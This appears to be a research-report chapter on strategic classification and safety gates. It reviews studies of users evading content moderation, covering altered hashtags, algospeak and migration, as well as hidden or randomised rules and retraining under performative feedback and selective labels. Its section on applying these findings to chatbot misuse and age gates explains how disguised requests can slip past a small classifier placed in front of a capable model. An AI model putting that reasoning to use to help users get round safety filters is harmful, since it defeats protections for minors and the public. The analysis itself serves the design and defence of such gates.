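Users can also be wrong because their knowledge is out of date. In *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?*, Shao, Xie and Yang (2025) study a gate that judges users one at a time and may change its rule each time. Users never see the current rule. They respond to a weighted average of past rules, in which each rule counts γ times as much as the next one, with γ between 0 and 1.

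In the worst case, the designer makes about 1/(1 − γ) times as many mistakes as it would if users knew the current rule. Suppose the designer finds the right rule after a long period of rewarding different signals. Deserving users keep adopting the old signals, so the gate keeps blocking them until the new rule outweighs the old one in their memory. That takes 7 decisions if γ is 0.9 and 69 if it is 0.99.

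Shao and colleagues also show that hiding the rule can make it harder for the designer to learn. Users who know the rule don't change their signals when no change would get them through the gate, so a blocked user's signals are their original ones. Users who misjudge the rule may change their signals and still be blocked. The designer then can't tell what their original signals were, and in some settings the designer's mistakes grow in proportion to the number of original signals that could have been changed into the same observed ones.

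These results assume that users arrive in the worst possible order and that the designer doesn't randomise. They also assume that some available rule would classify everyone correctly and that the designer learns after every decision whether it was correct. The last two assumptions are unrealistic for a safety gate, because no available rule is perfect and the designer seldom finds out which decisions were correct. The model also assumes that users know the past rules, as university applicants may know last year's cut-off, whereas a chatbot's users know only some past outcomes.

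The multipliers therefore don't predict any real gate's error rate, but the problem with memory is plausible. A nurse who has learned how to phrase clinical questions may get refusals after an update. An evader with outdated knowledge gets blocked too, which is a good reason to change a misuse gate from time to time. The company has to weigh the evaders it catches against the honest users who must learn the gate again.

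A company can also disclose part of a rule. In *Ambiguous Strategic Classification*, Hikri and Rosenfeld (2026) let the designer publish a set of possible rules and privately choose which one to use. The designer picks the real rule and the published set together, because the set shapes how users respond. OpenAI does something loosely similar when it names its signals without disclosing their weights, since many rules would fit that description.

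### Rules that use chance

A designer can publish a partly random rule instead of hiding a fixed one. *The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification* (Braverman and Garg, 2020) gives a simple example. Half of all users deserve to pass. Undeserving users can make themselves look deserving, but doing so uses up half of what they gain by passing. Every fixed rule gets half of its decisions wrong, because if it accepts users who look deserving, all users will look deserving. Suppose the gate accepts everyone who looks deserving and a random half of those who don't. Changing their signals now raises undeserving users' chances of passing from 50% to 100%. They would gain no more than they give up, so they don't change their signals, and 75% of decisions are correct.

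The idea works surprisingly well for the age gate. Suppose passing is worth 1 unit of effort to a user, and raising the score by one point takes 1 unit. The chance of passing rises steadily from zero at a score of 0.5 to certainty at 1.5. Users then gain nothing by raising their scores, because the effort is at least as great as the value of the extra chance. About 17% of minors pass and 17% of adults fail. A published threshold of 2 does slightly better, misclassifying 16% of each group, but only if adults adapt. If they don't, the best fixed threshold misclassifies 31% of each group, while the random rule still misclassifies 17%.

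If passing became worth twice as much, the chance of passing would have to rise half as steeply to keep people from responding, and the error rates would increase to about 20%.

Braverman and Garg study gates that use one signal, under fairly ordinary assumptions about how much effort it takes to change that signal. They prove that if the designer wants to maximize accuracy minus the effort deserving users spend, at least one of the best rules gives nobody a reason to change their signal.

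Such a rule is hard to keep. Once all users show their real signals, a sharp threshold of 1 will look slightly more accurate in the company's data. If the company switches, users learn the new rule and half of all minors get in. Braverman and Garg prove that every random rule that beats the best fixed one has this weakness, so a company that uses one has to commit to it, much as Frankel and Kartik's designer must commit to underusing the data.

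Random rules have practical problems too. Two people with identical signals can get different results, which is hard to justify to the one who fails and may be illegal in some settings. If users can try again with a fresh draw, a 50% chance of passing rises to 94% over four attempts. And a gate against very serious harm can't deliberately let through a share of borderline requests.

A company may find it easier to commit to using noisy signals than to making random decisions, because if it has arranged to receive only rough or noisy data, it can't later go back to using the exact data. Braverman and Garg construct cases in which noisier signals make the gate more accurate, and others in which they even out error rates between groups that differ in how easily they can change their signals. These are theoretical examples with a single signal, so they don't show that adding noise to a real gate's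 data would help.

*On Randomized Algorithms in Online Strategic Classification*, by Hutton, Melrod and Shao (2026), studies a designer who learns a good rule while judging users one at a time, drawing a rule at random for each. In this setting, the designer does better by showing users the drawn rule before they respond. If users know only the probabilities, the designer's excess mistakes, compared with the best single rule, can grow in proportion to the number of users. Showing them the drawn rule can reduce that growth to the square root of the number of users, the same rate as when nobody games the gate.

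When a perfect rule exists, randomising reduces the worst-case number of mistakes at first but not in the long run. For the simplest class of rules Hutton and colleagues consider, if each user could switch to any of 100 other sets of signals, the advantage would disappear after roughly 10,000 decisions. A large chatbot would make that many decisions very quickly.

Their algorithms sometimes have the designer announce that everyone will pass. Users then have no reason to change their signals, so the designer sees the real ones. A company might accept this for a mild age restriction, but not for a gate that withholds dangerous instructions.

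### What a blocked user needs to know

People also need some disclosure to correct a gate's mistakes. They need to know why they were blocked, but not the weight of every signal. An adult wrongly placed in ChatGPT's teen experience needs to know that the company has estimated their age as under 18 and how to challenge that. The appeal relies on a selfie or an identity document, so the weight of late-night activity is irrelevant to it. Publishing the weights would mainly help people who want to pass without an appeal. Some of them are adults who object to the selfie, but many are minors.

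Article 17 of the EU's Digital Services Act similarly requires hosting services, which store information at their users' request, to give a statement of reasons when they restrict a user's content, payments, service or account. The duty applies when they impose the restriction because the user's information is illegal or breaks their terms. The statement must give the facts behind the decision, the legal or contractual ground, any use of automated means and the ways to appeal. It must be as specific as reasonably possible, but Article 17 doesn't require services to disclose a classifier's weights. The duty also doesn't cover deceptive, high-volume commercial content, such as spam.

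How far Article 17 applies to AI chatbots is uncertain, because the Act has no separate category for them. A chatbot that stores conversations or lets users share them does some hosting. Closing an account because its owner's messages broke the terms looks like the clearest case for a statement of reasons. Refusing to answer a question fits less well, since the company is withholding the model's output, not restricting something the user posted. Moving an account into a teen experience fits worst, because the company is acting on the user's estimated age, not on illegal or forbidden content. Treating a chatbot's web search as a search engine under the Act wouldn't settle the matter, since Article 17 applies to hosting services.

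EU data protection law may reach further when an automated decision has serious effects on someone. In February 2025, the EU's Court of Justice ruled on the case of a customer whom a mobile phone company rejected after an automated credit check. The court held that people are entitled to an intelligible explanation of how a company actually used their data, and that a complex formula would not be enough. It suggested that a company could explain how far different data would have changed the result.

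That kind of explanation is useful to a borrower, who can pay off a debt, but an explanation from an age gate would show a minor which signal to change. If the law doesn't require more detail, a company that has to explain an age decision would do better to describe the kinds of data it used and offer a good appeal.

A misuse gate can safely give a fuller explanation when it blocks a question because of the harm the answer could do. If a nurse learns that the gate withheld an answer because the question asked for a lethal dose, the nurse can ask about safe dosing or monitoring instead. The same explanation doesn't help a poisoner, who still needs the lethal dose. But if the gate blocked the question because of a suspicious phrase or a new account, an equally full explanation would show the poisoner how to get the answer next time.

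## What evasion of content moderation shows

Social media companies have used automated rules to restrict posts for more than a decade, and users have changed their wording to evade them for nearly as long. This is probably the longest record of ordinary people adapting to safety rules. These users had their own reasons for evading the rules, whereas much of the other evidence about gates comes from simulated users or paid research participants.

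### Instagram's restricted tags

Around April 2012, Instagram blocked searches for some hashtags that promoted eating disorders and put warnings on others. In *#thyghgapp*, Chancellor, Pater and colleagues (2016) studied how people who used these tags responded. In late 2014 they collected public posts, starting from nine related tags that Instagram hadn't blocked. These led them to 72 popular tags and 6.5 million posts, the earliest from January 2011. Instagram had restricted 17 of the most popular tags. The researchers searched for tags that resembled those 17, checked the results by hand and identified 672 altered spellings.

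About 2.4 million posts carried a restricted tag or an altered version of one, and 51% of them had only altered versions. The alterations became more complex over time. Communities that used altered tags showed 15% to 30% more participation and support than those that used the original tags, and their posts contained more toxic and self-harm content. Chancellor and colleagues concluded that the community was thriving despite the restrictions.

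This doesn't show that the restrictions made anyone worse. People who bother to learn a new spelling are probably more committed than those who don't, and they might have posted more extreme material under any tag. *#anorexia, #anarexia, #anarexyia* (Stewart, Chancellor and colleagues, 2017) reanalyzes the same posts, comparing each user's posts with one another. Posts with more heavily altered spellings got slightly more likes but no more comments. Much of the gap in engagement may therefore come from differences between users.

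To see who was driving the change, Stewart and colleagues counted how many characters someone would have to add, remove or replace to turn a restricted tag into its altered version. New arrivals used the most heavily altered spellings. Individuals drifted back towards standard spelling the longer they stayed, but each new wave of arrivals pushed the community further from it.

One explanation is that newcomers wanted to prove they belonged. Another is that some of them were returning users who had opened new accounts after Instagram banned their old ones. The researchers couldn't check this because Instagram's data didn't include when users joined. If the second explanation is right, some of the new accounts a company studies to learn how beginners behave may belong to its most experienced evaders.

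### How much of the change the rule caused

People misspell words for many reasons, so counting altered spellings doesn't measure evasion. Stewart and colleagues therefore compared Instagram with Twitter, which hadn't restricted the tags. Their Twitter sample was 4,043 tweets from January 2012 to June 2014 that used the original or altered tags.

| | Instagram (restricted) | Twitter (unrestricted) |
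|---|---|---|
| Posts with an altered spelling | 51.9% | 15.0% |
| Change after April 2012 | up 13.1 percentage points | no significant change |

Altered spellings on Twitter were also milder. Of the 608 tweets with an altered spelling, only 23 had one that differed from the original by more than one character.

This is good evidence that Instagram's rule caused much of the change. The Twitter figure also gives a rough idea of how much spelling varies without a rule. If Twitter is a fair guide, nearly three in ten of the Instagram posts with altered spellings would have had them anyway. But it may not be, because the two services had somewhat different users and the list of spellings came from Instagram, so the comparison could miss spellings used only on Twitter.

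The count on Instagram could also be too low. The search began with the restricted tags and could find only words that still looked like them. It missed people who switched to unrelated words, as well as posts that Instagram deleted before the researchers collected their data. All studies of evasion have this problem, because researchers find only the kinds they can recognise.

These studies are even weaker evidence about harm, because none of them measured whether fewer people developed eating disorders. They show that a committed group found a way round the rule, but not how many others it stopped. The data leave out, for example, a fifteen-year-old who searched for a restricted tag in 2012, found nothing and gave up, even though the restriction was meant for people like her.

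### Vaccine posts

*Folk Theories of Avoiding Content Moderation* (Moran, Grasso and Koltai, 2022) examined the posts and disappearing "stories" of a sample of vaccine-opposed influencers on Instagram and sorted their evasion tactics into themes. Some tactics disguised words related to vaccines, while others made creative use of Instagram's own features. The researchers call this folk theorising because users were building their own unofficial knowledge of what made posts visible.

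A close reading like this is a good way to find tactics that a search for known spellings would miss, but it can't show that they work. A post may stay up because the tactic worked or because the filter would have left it up anyway, and its author can't tell which.

Twitter's attempt to moderate vaccine content shows how hard it is to judge a policy from the volume of posts. According to *Explaining Twitter's inability to effectively moderate content during the COVID-19 pandemic*, communities sceptical of vaccines produced about 25% of the sampled tweets before the company's moderation policies began and about 60% by the end of 2022. The retweet rate for their tweets also rose, from roughly one per 500 followers to one per 200.

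Most of these communities grew more active than pro-vaccine accounts did, and more active than expected from their own earlier trends. The researchers suggest that some users may have been reacting against the restrictions, but vaccinated people may also have lost interest in the subject at a different rate from people who objected to vaccination. Neither explanation requires users to have disguised their wording.

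### People who disguise harmless posts

Many people who use "algospeak", coded language meant to get past an algorithm, aren't trying to post anything harmful. Klug, Steen and Yurechko (2023), in *How Algorithm Awareness Impacts Algospeak Use on TikTok*, found that creators used it to avoid what they saw as unjust penalties for videos about harmless subjects.

The three researchers interviewed 19 TikTok creators in June and July 2022. They recruited them by searching the app for 70 coded terms and messaging 198 people who had used one. The interviewees were 19 to 32 years old and had 14,000 to 554,000 followers. Their videos covered subjects such as sex education, gay and transgender life, racism and books.

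One creator who made videos about sexual assault said TikTok had removed one of them for harassment because it contained the word "harassment". Another described posting a video on gay and transgender issues eleven times before TikTok distributed it normally. Creators worked out what to avoid from experiences like these, from TikTok's published guidelines, and from watching what other creators avoided.

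The creators didn't all reach the same conclusions. One talked openly about abortion rights and was surprised that others thought they had to disguise the word. The interviews record what creators believed about a rule they could see no better than the researchers could, and they don't include TikTok's account of each case. Since the researchers recruited only people who already used coded language, the interviews also can't show how common it is. No recent count seems to exist for any large platform.

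The beliefs still matter because people act on them, as the listeners did in the music-player experiment by Cen and colleagues. Klug and colleagues found that creators' coded language often got in the way of making good videos. Several creators also thought that TikTok had learned to recognize their substitutes, so they had to keep inventing new ones and hoping that viewers would understand. These difficulties are what Milli and colleagues call a social burden, and honest users face them again each time the filter catches up.

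Content moderation affects news organisations as well. Erika Marzano of the German broadcaster Deutsche Welle told journalism.co.uk that videos about drug policy or extremism were sometimes flagged almost immediately. *Euphemisms and alternative spellings of sex and drugs* reports that her team now alters sensitive words in its videos. The anthropologist Kendra Calhoun calls such changes "linguistic self-censorship". She told the Illinois News Bureau that TikTok's moderation practices most heavily affect people who are already marginalised.

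Disguised language is therefore a poor signal of bad intent. Suppose 1% of posts break the rules and half of those use coded words. If 2% of harmless posts also use them, about 20% of coded posts break the rules. If fear of being wrongly blocked raises the share of harmless posts that use coded words to 10%, only about 5% of coded posts break the rules. The filter's mistakes have made the signal less informative, even though rule-breakers behave as before. A company that then treated coded language as suspicious would block more harmless posts and give the people who write them another reason to disguise their language.

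### What happens to people who leave

Some users respond to moderation by moving to another site and continuing there. *Do Platform Migrations Compromise Content Moderation?* (Horta Ribeiro, Jhaver and colleagues, 2020) follows two communities that moved from Reddit to their own websites. The_Donald, a forum for supporters of Donald Trump, moved in February 2020 after Reddit stopped most of its members from posting. Incels, a forum of men who believed their looks doomed them to loneliness, moved in November 2017 after Reddit banned it.

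The researchers collected everything that members posted publicly in the 120 days before each move and the 120 days after.

| | The_Donald, before | The_Donald, after | Incels, before | Incels, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People who posted | 80,002 | 38,510 | 18,088 | 2,270 |
| Posts and comments | 2.95 million | 2.67 million | 358,000 | 411,000 |

One community lost 52% of its members and the other lost 87%, but their output changed much less. The_Donald produced about 10% fewer posts and Incels about 15% more.

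Horta Ribeiro and colleagues report much larger falls in posting because they measured the change differently. They fitted one trend line to the daily figures before the move and another to those after it, then compared the two lines at the date of the move. On that measure, daily posts fell by 55% of their earlier average at The_Donald and by 73% at Incels. The drop in new members at Incels was 150% of the earlier average, which is possible only because the forum had been growing fast and the researchers measured the drop from the level the trend had reached by the move.

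Posting then rose again. At Incels, it grew at about its old pace from the lower starting point. At The_Donald, the recovery coincided with the protests after the killing of George Floyd in May 2020 and disappears if those weeks are left out. So the trend estimates are better for judging what the restriction did, provided that the earlier growth would have continued, though the raw totals better reflect how much material the communities went on producing.

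Members who moved posted more per person than the community had before the bans, but this was because less active members stayed behind, not because the bans made people post more. The researchers found 8,651 usernames from The_Donald and 286 from Incels that appeared on both Reddit and the community's new site. These users had been unusually active on Reddit, and after the move they typically posted 43% less at The_Donald and 31% less at Incels.

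Their posts did get worse in one of the two communities. Among posts at The_Donald that mentioned the group's usual targets, the share that a classifier rated as severely toxic rose by 0.9 percentage points, or 42% of its earlier level. The share also rose among people with matching usernames, so the increase wasn't only due to which users had moved. There was no significant change at Incels. The researchers don't claim to know whether a smaller, angrier community does less damage than a larger, milder one, and their data aren't enough to determine it.

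They also followed each community to only one destination, so they missed people who scattered across several sites or joined another Reddit forum. Voat, a site that resembled Reddit but had looser rules, took in many displaced users. *Reddit Deplatforming and Toxicity Dynamics on Generalist Voat Communities* (2025) points out that Voat already had ordinary forums about games and technology whose members had nothing to do with the bans. A full account of displacement would have to include what happened to those members.

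Studies of other bans found similarly mixed results. *Investigating the heterogenous effects of a massive content moderation intervention via Difference-in-Differences* (2024) cites one study in which people who left Reddit became drastically less active on their new platforms. In another, about banned influencers, toxicity among their fans fell overall, but some users became much more active and toxic. Talk of leaving is an unreliable guide to these effects. *Reddit Community Interventions and Cross-Platform Response* (2026) finds that what people on Voat said about migration could differ from how active the site became.

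### A disguise has to be readable

People who stay and disguise their posts can also lose reach, because some readers can't decode them. Deutsche Welle publishes in 32 languages, and Marzano said her team avoids euphemisms because they can be specific to a language, culture or group. The team settles for lighter alterations that more people can read.

Fillies, Robertson and Hancock (2026), in *Algospeak, Hiding in the Open*, put this trade-off into a formula. Let *U*(*d*) be the share of readers who still understand a message at a level of disguise *d*, and let *D*(*d*) be the chance that the filter catches it. Both fall as *d* rises. Someone who wants to reach as many people as possible chooses the *d* that maximises

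*U*(*d*) × [1 − *D*(*d*)].

They expect the share of readers who understand a message and the share of messages the filter catches to follow S-shaped curves as the disguise gets heavier, staying high at first and then dropping quickly. How much an evader can achieve depends on which share drops first. In an invented example, the two curves are equally steep. Half of readers have lost the meaning at a disguise level of 3, and the filter catches half of the messages at the level shown in the table.

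| Level at which the filter catches half | Best level of disguise | Audience reached, on average |
|---|---|---|
| 2 (filter fails before readers do) | 2.5 | 53% |
| 3 (both fail together) | 3 | 25% |
| 4 (readers fail first) | 3.5 | 7% |

A filter can be useful even if it misses some disguised messages. Once it decodes them about as well as the audience does, an evader using the best available disguise loses three-quarters of that audience.

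Fillies and colleagues wrote 20 false statements about COVID-19 and disguised each in seven ways at five levels, producing 700 messages. They asked seven language models whether each message contained misinformation and, separately, what the original words were. Heavier disguise reduced detection significantly in 42 of the 49 combinations of model and disguise, and it reduced the models' ability to identify the original words in 33.

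The type of disguise mattered more than the model. The type that defeated detection soonest also destroyed the meaning soonest. With that type, all seven models failed to recover most altered words after about one change or less, but they kept flagging most of the statements until two to four words had changed. Moderators have to worry about other disguises, which reduced detection more than understanding.

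No people took part in the reading test, and people who share the writer's background might decode far more than a model would. The messages were also short, in English and about a single subject. Several of the models were small or fairly old, so the best current detectors would probably do better.

Coded language can also be harmless. *"Newspaper Eat" Means "Not Tasty"* (2026) tests whether language models can recognise it in real Chinese customer reviews, where, as the title suggests, the hidden message may just be that the food was bad. Gemini 2.5 Flash found most of the coded reviews but wrongly flagged more of the ordinary ones. Qwen2.5-7B wrongly flagged the fewest, and DeepSeek-V3.2 best balanced finding coded reviews with avoiding false flags. A company using any of these models would still have to decide whether the coded posts broke a rule.

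### From posts to requests

None of these studies covered requests to an AI product, so applying them to a misuse gate requires inference. The most important difference is that a request has to make sense only to the model, not to a crowd of people as a post does. A user can therefore use an obscure code without needing a community to agree on it or losing an audience.

That should favour evaders when the gate is a small classifier in front of a much more capable model. In the invented example, suppose the filter still catches half of the messages at level 2, but the reader is now a model that can interpret messages disguised up to level 5. With the best disguise, a message then gets past the filter and is still understood 91% of the time, up from 53%.

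But the capable reader can also do the checking. If a model works out what a request means before deciding whether to answer, a disguise that hides the meaning from the check also keeps the model from understanding what it is being asked to do. The evaders' 25% chance in the second row of the table assumes that an equally good filter and reader make their mistakes independently. When a single reading serves both purposes, that chance should in principle disappear.

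Disguised messages will probably still get past filters in practice, because understanding a message and recognising it as harmful are partly separate abilities. Fillies and colleagues found disguises that stopped models from flagging a statement even though the models could still recover the words. Having the most capable model check every request also costs more than running a small classifier. Checking the answer instead may be cheaper. A chatbot normally has to write something its user can read, so the harmful part may be in plain language even if the request wasn't.

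Interpreting a message correctly doesn't reveal the user's purpose, either, since a nurse and a poisoner can ask the same question. The studies of coded language are about people who hid what they were saying, but someone who misuses a chatbot may only have to hide why they want the information.

The evidence on migration also applies poorly to AI products. The_Donald and Incels lost members because a forum is worth less when fewer people are in it. A person who switches to another chatbot leaves no community behind and loses only whatever the new one does worse. Moving should therefore be easier for users of AI products than it was for these communities, and harder to observe because their conversations are private.

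Evidence from the evasion of content moderation is less useful for age gates, because most of their signals, such as the hours when someone is active, aren't words that an audience has to understand.

A misuse gate could be easier on honest users than TikTok's filter was. The creators on TikTok disguised their words because they thought the filter reacted to words regardless of context. A model that reads the whole request can often tell a question about surviving harassment from an attempt to harass someone. If users trusted it to do that, fewer honest people would have a reason to write in code, and coded language would be better evidence of evasion than it is on TikTok.

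## Retraining and measuring a gate after users have changed

The TikTok creators who kept inventing new code words thought the filter was learning the old ones. When users adapt, a company usually retrains its classifier on recent data and deploys the new version. But those data come from people who were responding to the previous version, and the company often has correct labels for only some of them. Repeated retraining can therefore settle on a poor gate, or never settle, while the company's own figures look good.

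### Data that depend on the model

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) treats a population's data as dependent on the model a company deploys. For a model with parameters θ, such as a gate's weights and threshold, *D*(θ) stands for the population's signals and true outcomes once that model is in use. Strategic classification is a special case in which *D*(θ) is the original population after every user has made a best response to θ.

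The performative risk of a model is its average loss on the data it brings about:

PR(θ) = E<sub>*Z*∼*D*(θ)</sub>[ℓ(*Z*; θ)].

Here *Z* is one user's signals and true outcome, and ℓ measures how badly the model does on that user. A performatively optimal model has the lowest performative risk. A performatively stable model, θ<sub>S</sub>, does better than any other model on the data that θ<sub>S</sub> itself produces:

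θ<sub>S</sub> = argmin<sub>θ</sub> E<sub>*Z*∼*D*(θ<sub>S</sub>)</sub>[ℓ(*Z*; θ)].

A company that retrains a stable model gets the same model back. To find the optimal model, the company would have to compare each candidate on the data users would produce in response to that candidate, and it has never seen most of that data.

### When retraining settles down

Suppose that whenever a company retrains its gate, the threshold that best fits the new data is

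*t*′ = 1 + 0.5*t*,

where *t* is the threshold that was in force when it collected them. Raising the threshold by one point makes users respond enough to push the next threshold up by another half a point. Starting from 0, the company gets 1, then 1.5, then 1.75, and approaches 2. If users respond more strongly and the factor is 1.2 instead of 0.5, it gets 1, 2.2, 3.64 and 5.37, and the threshold grows without limit.

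Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a single stable model if

ε < γ/β.

- Sensitivity, ε, is the most that the data can move when the parameters change by one unit. The measure is the earth mover's distance, the least work it would take to reshape one distribution into the other, as if both were piles of soil.
- Strong convexity, γ, is the least that the loss curves upwards around the best model. If γ is large, the data point firmly to one model, and a small change in the data can't move it far.
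- Smoothness, β, is the fastest that the slope of the loss can change as the model or the data change. A small β means that no small shift in the data has an outsized effect on training.

Each round of retraining then reduces the distance to the stable model to at most εβ/γ times its previous value. The threshold example fits the theorem exactly if the loss is half the squared distance between the threshold and the value the data indicate. Then γ and β are both 1 and ε is the factor in front of *t*, so a factor of 0.5 meets the condition but 1.2 doesn't.

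If any part of the condition fails, retraining may never settle. In one of their examples, retraining produces a high value whenever the current one is low and a low value whenever it is high, so it alternates between the two forever. Dalvi and colleagues' spam filter behaved similarly when both sides kept adapting.

Perdomo and colleagues also simulated retraining on credit data from 18,357 people, who could change three of their ten features. Retraining settled within a few rounds when sensitivity was low and failed to settle when it was high. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) has since extended stability guarantees to a much wider range of problems. But a company seldom knows how sensitive its users are, and a simple count of wrong decisions is neither smooth nor strongly convex. The condition is therefore more useful as a list of what can go wrong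 than as a test for a company to run on its gate.

A company can counter strong feedback by penalising large values when it retrains, a standard technique called regularisation. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026) studies retraining in which each new model is a fixed component plus a multiple of the last model, as in the threshold example. Adding a penalty of size δ divides the whole update by 1 + δ. A penalty of 0.5 therefore reduces a factor of 1.2 to 0.8, and the threshold approaches 3.33 instead of growing forever. The penalty also changes the value the threshold settles at, so the stable gate may not be the one the company wanted.

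Hardt also shows that two updates are enough to measure how strong the feedback is. In the first example the threshold rises by 1 and then by 0.5, so the factor is 0.5, and the company can calculate the stable threshold of 2 without running the remaining rounds. This stops working if users are also changing for other reasons. The theory also assumes that outcomes shift smoothly with predictions. Users who jump over a threshold may not behave that way, so the theory suits a gate less well than it suits his main example, predicted watch time for videos.

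### A stable gate can be a bad one

The age gate from earlier sections shows how retraining can stop too soon. Suppose it screens equal numbers of minors and adults, everyone can raise their score by up to 1, and the company knows every user's true age. With a threshold of 1, most accounts scoring exactly 1 belong to minors. The company retrains and raises the threshold slightly to exclude them, and users raise their scores to match.

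This continues until the threshold reaches 1.5. Half of the accounts at the threshold now belong to adults, so excluding those accounts would no longer reduce mistakes. The gate is stable, but it lets in 31% of minors and rejects 7% of adults, an average error of 19%. A threshold of 2 would have an average error of 16%.

The company can't tell from its existing data that a threshold of 2 is better. Tested on accounts collected at a threshold of 1.5, a threshold of 2 appears to have an average error of 26%, because those accounts don't reflect how adults would respond to the stricter rule. To find out, the company has to predict users' responses or try the higher threshold and wait for users to respond. Frankel and Kartik's designer, who kept refitting a rule, had the same problem.

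Perdomo and colleagues prove that the distance between a stable model and an optimal one is at most 2*L*ε/γ, where *L* is the maximum rate at which the loss changes with a user's data, ε is the sensitivity, and γ measures how strongly convex the loss is. The two models are therefore guaranteed to be close when users barely respond to the gate, but in that case there is little evasion to worry about. An optimal gate also minimizes only the loss the company chose, which may leave out the effort honest users make to pass.

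### How often to retrain

How often a company retrains its gate affects how users try to evade it. If a spam filter stays in place for months, spammers do best to study it and write messages that get past it. If the company retrains every couple of hours and spammers change tactics once a week, the filter they studied will soon be replaced, so they do better to consider how their messages will affect the next one. *Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?* (Zrnic, Mazumdar and colleagues, 2021) uses this example to argue that the side that adapts more slowly leads and the other responds. When the company is the faster side, users choose their behavior based on how they expect it to respond.

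Both sides can be better off when users lead. In one of their examples, a company predicts an outcome from a signal that every user can raise by up to 2. If the company leads, users raise it by 2. If users lead, they raise it by only 1, because raising it further would make the company cut the signal's weight so much that users would be worse off. When the signal's true weight is 1, having users lead reduces the company's avoidable loss from 0.4 to 0.25 and increases users' gain from gaming from 0.4 to 0.5.

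This example is rather unusual because the company's rule has no constant term, so it can't subtract a rise that is the same for everyone. In the classification problems that Zrnic and colleagues simulated, the advantage appeared when few people deserved to pass and the undeserving could change their signals a lot. It vanished when 90% deserved to pass or when users could change their signals only a little.

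A company that reacts quickly to its users also lets them steer it. Zrnic and colleagues cite research on ride-hailing drivers who logged off together so that the pricing algorithm would detect a shortage and raise fares. Organised evaders might similarly influence a safety gate that retrains automatically on user behaviour.

Couto, Barsotti and Santos (2025), in *Collective dynamics of strategic classification*, reach a less favourable conclusion about speed. They model many lenders and applicants who gradually switch to whatever has worked for others. Lenders choose a moderate or a strict threshold. Applicants who would repay can make an extra effort to look better. Applicants who wouldn't repay can fake their details at a cost of 1 or actually improve at a cost of 5, and a loan is worth 50 to them. Strict lenders reject the fakers, whom moderate lenders can't detect, but they also reject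 applicants who would repay but haven't made the extra effort.

When half of the applicants are good, the model always ends with strict lenders, good applicants paying to look better, and bad applicants faking without success. When 85% are good, it can also end with moderate lenders and applicants who fake successfully, which is the outcome lenders like least. In one version of the model, this outcome followed from 30% of starting points if lenders and applicants adapted equally fast, and from 52% if lenders adapted five times as fast.

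The likely reason is that moderate lenders do well at first, because strict ones turn away good applicants who haven't yet made the extra effort. Fast lenders all become moderate before those applicants adapt, and good applicants then have no reason to make the effort. A lender that became strict at that point would lose most of its customers.

Couto and colleagues suggest that their result may differ from Zrnic and colleagues' because their model has many institutions instead of one. Their lenders also copy one another's thresholds, whereas the company in the Zrnic model fits its rule to new data. A company with a single gate is closer to the Zrnic model in both respects, but companies with competing chatbots may watch each other too. Neither model has been tested on real users, so the two don't support a general rule that faster retraining is better.

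Better detection helped much more than speed. When Couto and colleagues let moderate lenders recognise all faking, 96% of starting points led to the best outcome for everyone, in which lenders are moderate, good applicants make no extra effort and bad applicants improve. Perfect detection is unrealistic, so they also tried recourse, in which strict lenders tell rejected applicants how to qualify. Bad applicants then usually improved, but good ones often still had to make extra effort.

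From some starting points, recourse instead produced cycles in which lenders relaxed, faking spread, lenders tightened, and applicants went back to improving. If real gates go through such cycles, a company that measures evasion once could easily mistake a period of low evasion for a solution. Of the two kinds of safety gate, only a misuse gate could offer this recourse.

### When the company doesn't learn the truth

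Most of these results assume that the company eventually finds out whether each decision was right. But a lender finds out only whether the people it accepted repaid their loans, never whether the people it rejected would have. This is the selective labels problem, in which an earlier decision determines whose outcomes can be observed. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) compares it to verification bias in medicine, where a diagnostic test can seem more or less accurate than it is because doctors confirm the diagnosis only in selected patients.

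An age gate's blind spot is roughly the opposite of a lender's. Adults it blocks can appeal and prove their age, but a minor who passes has no reason to say so. If the company counts every unchallenged pass as correct, minors who evaded the gate enter the training data as adults, and the next model is trained to treat their signals as typical of adults.

In this invented example, 100 accounts belong to minors and 900 to adults. Every blocked adult appeals successfully, and the company treats all other decisions as correct. After some minors learn to pass, the retrained gate is more lenient towards accounts like theirs, so it also blocks fewer adults.

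| | Before evasion | After evasion and retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Minors blocked | 88 | 50 |
| Minors who pass and count as adults | 12 | 50 |
| Adults blocked | 45 | 30 |
| Accuracy the company measures | 95.5% | 97.0% |
| True accuracy | 94.3% | 92.0% |

The company's figures improve and it gets fewer complaints, while the share of minors it stops falls from 88% to 50%. A misuse gate can fail in the same way, with even less evidence to correct it, because an appeal can't prove that a request was innocent.

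Missing labels can mislead retraining even when nobody reacts to the gate. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) gives an example in which every applicant would repay a loan, but the lender's rule accepts only a tenth of them. If the lender also had outcomes for the applicants it rejected, it would learn that the signal it uses doesn't predict repayment. It sees only that the applicants it accepted repaid, so it trusts the signal more each time it retrains and keeps rejecting the other 90%.

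A common correction for unrepresentative data is to give extra weight to underrepresented kinds of cases. But if a gate blocks every account below a threshold, some kinds of account are missing from the data altogether, so there is nothing to reweight. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova, 2018) finds that standard corrections often fail for selective labels, even when the data record everything relevant to the earlier decisions. It suggests filling some of the gaps with human experts' judgements where these are consistent. That could help with plainly harmless requests, but it would fail for evaders who consistently fool the experts as well.

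Valdrighi and colleagues propose a more cautious remedy. For each person whose outcome is missing, the company sets a lower and an upper limit on the chance of a good outcome, then trains the model against roughly the worst case within those limits. If the range is equally wide for all these people, the error in each round is at most proportional to their share of the population multiplied by the width of the range. With labels missing for 40% of people and a range 0.2 wide, that product is 0.08, compared with 0.4 if the company knows nothing about them and the range is 1 wide. In a simulated lending problem, this method performed almost as well as retraining with every label. However, it needs trustworthy limits, and the company can't get them from the gate's own records if those records already count evaders as adults.

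### Learning from signals that nobody has changed

Gaming makes the problem of selective labels worse, because the people whose outcomes a lender sees are the ones with a reason to change their signals. *Strategic Apple Tasting* (Harris, Podimata and Wu, 2023) proposes learning only from data that are certain to be unaltered. In the paper's model, users make the smallest change that gets them accepted, so evaders end up exactly on the threshold, and accepted users who score well above it must be showing their real signals.

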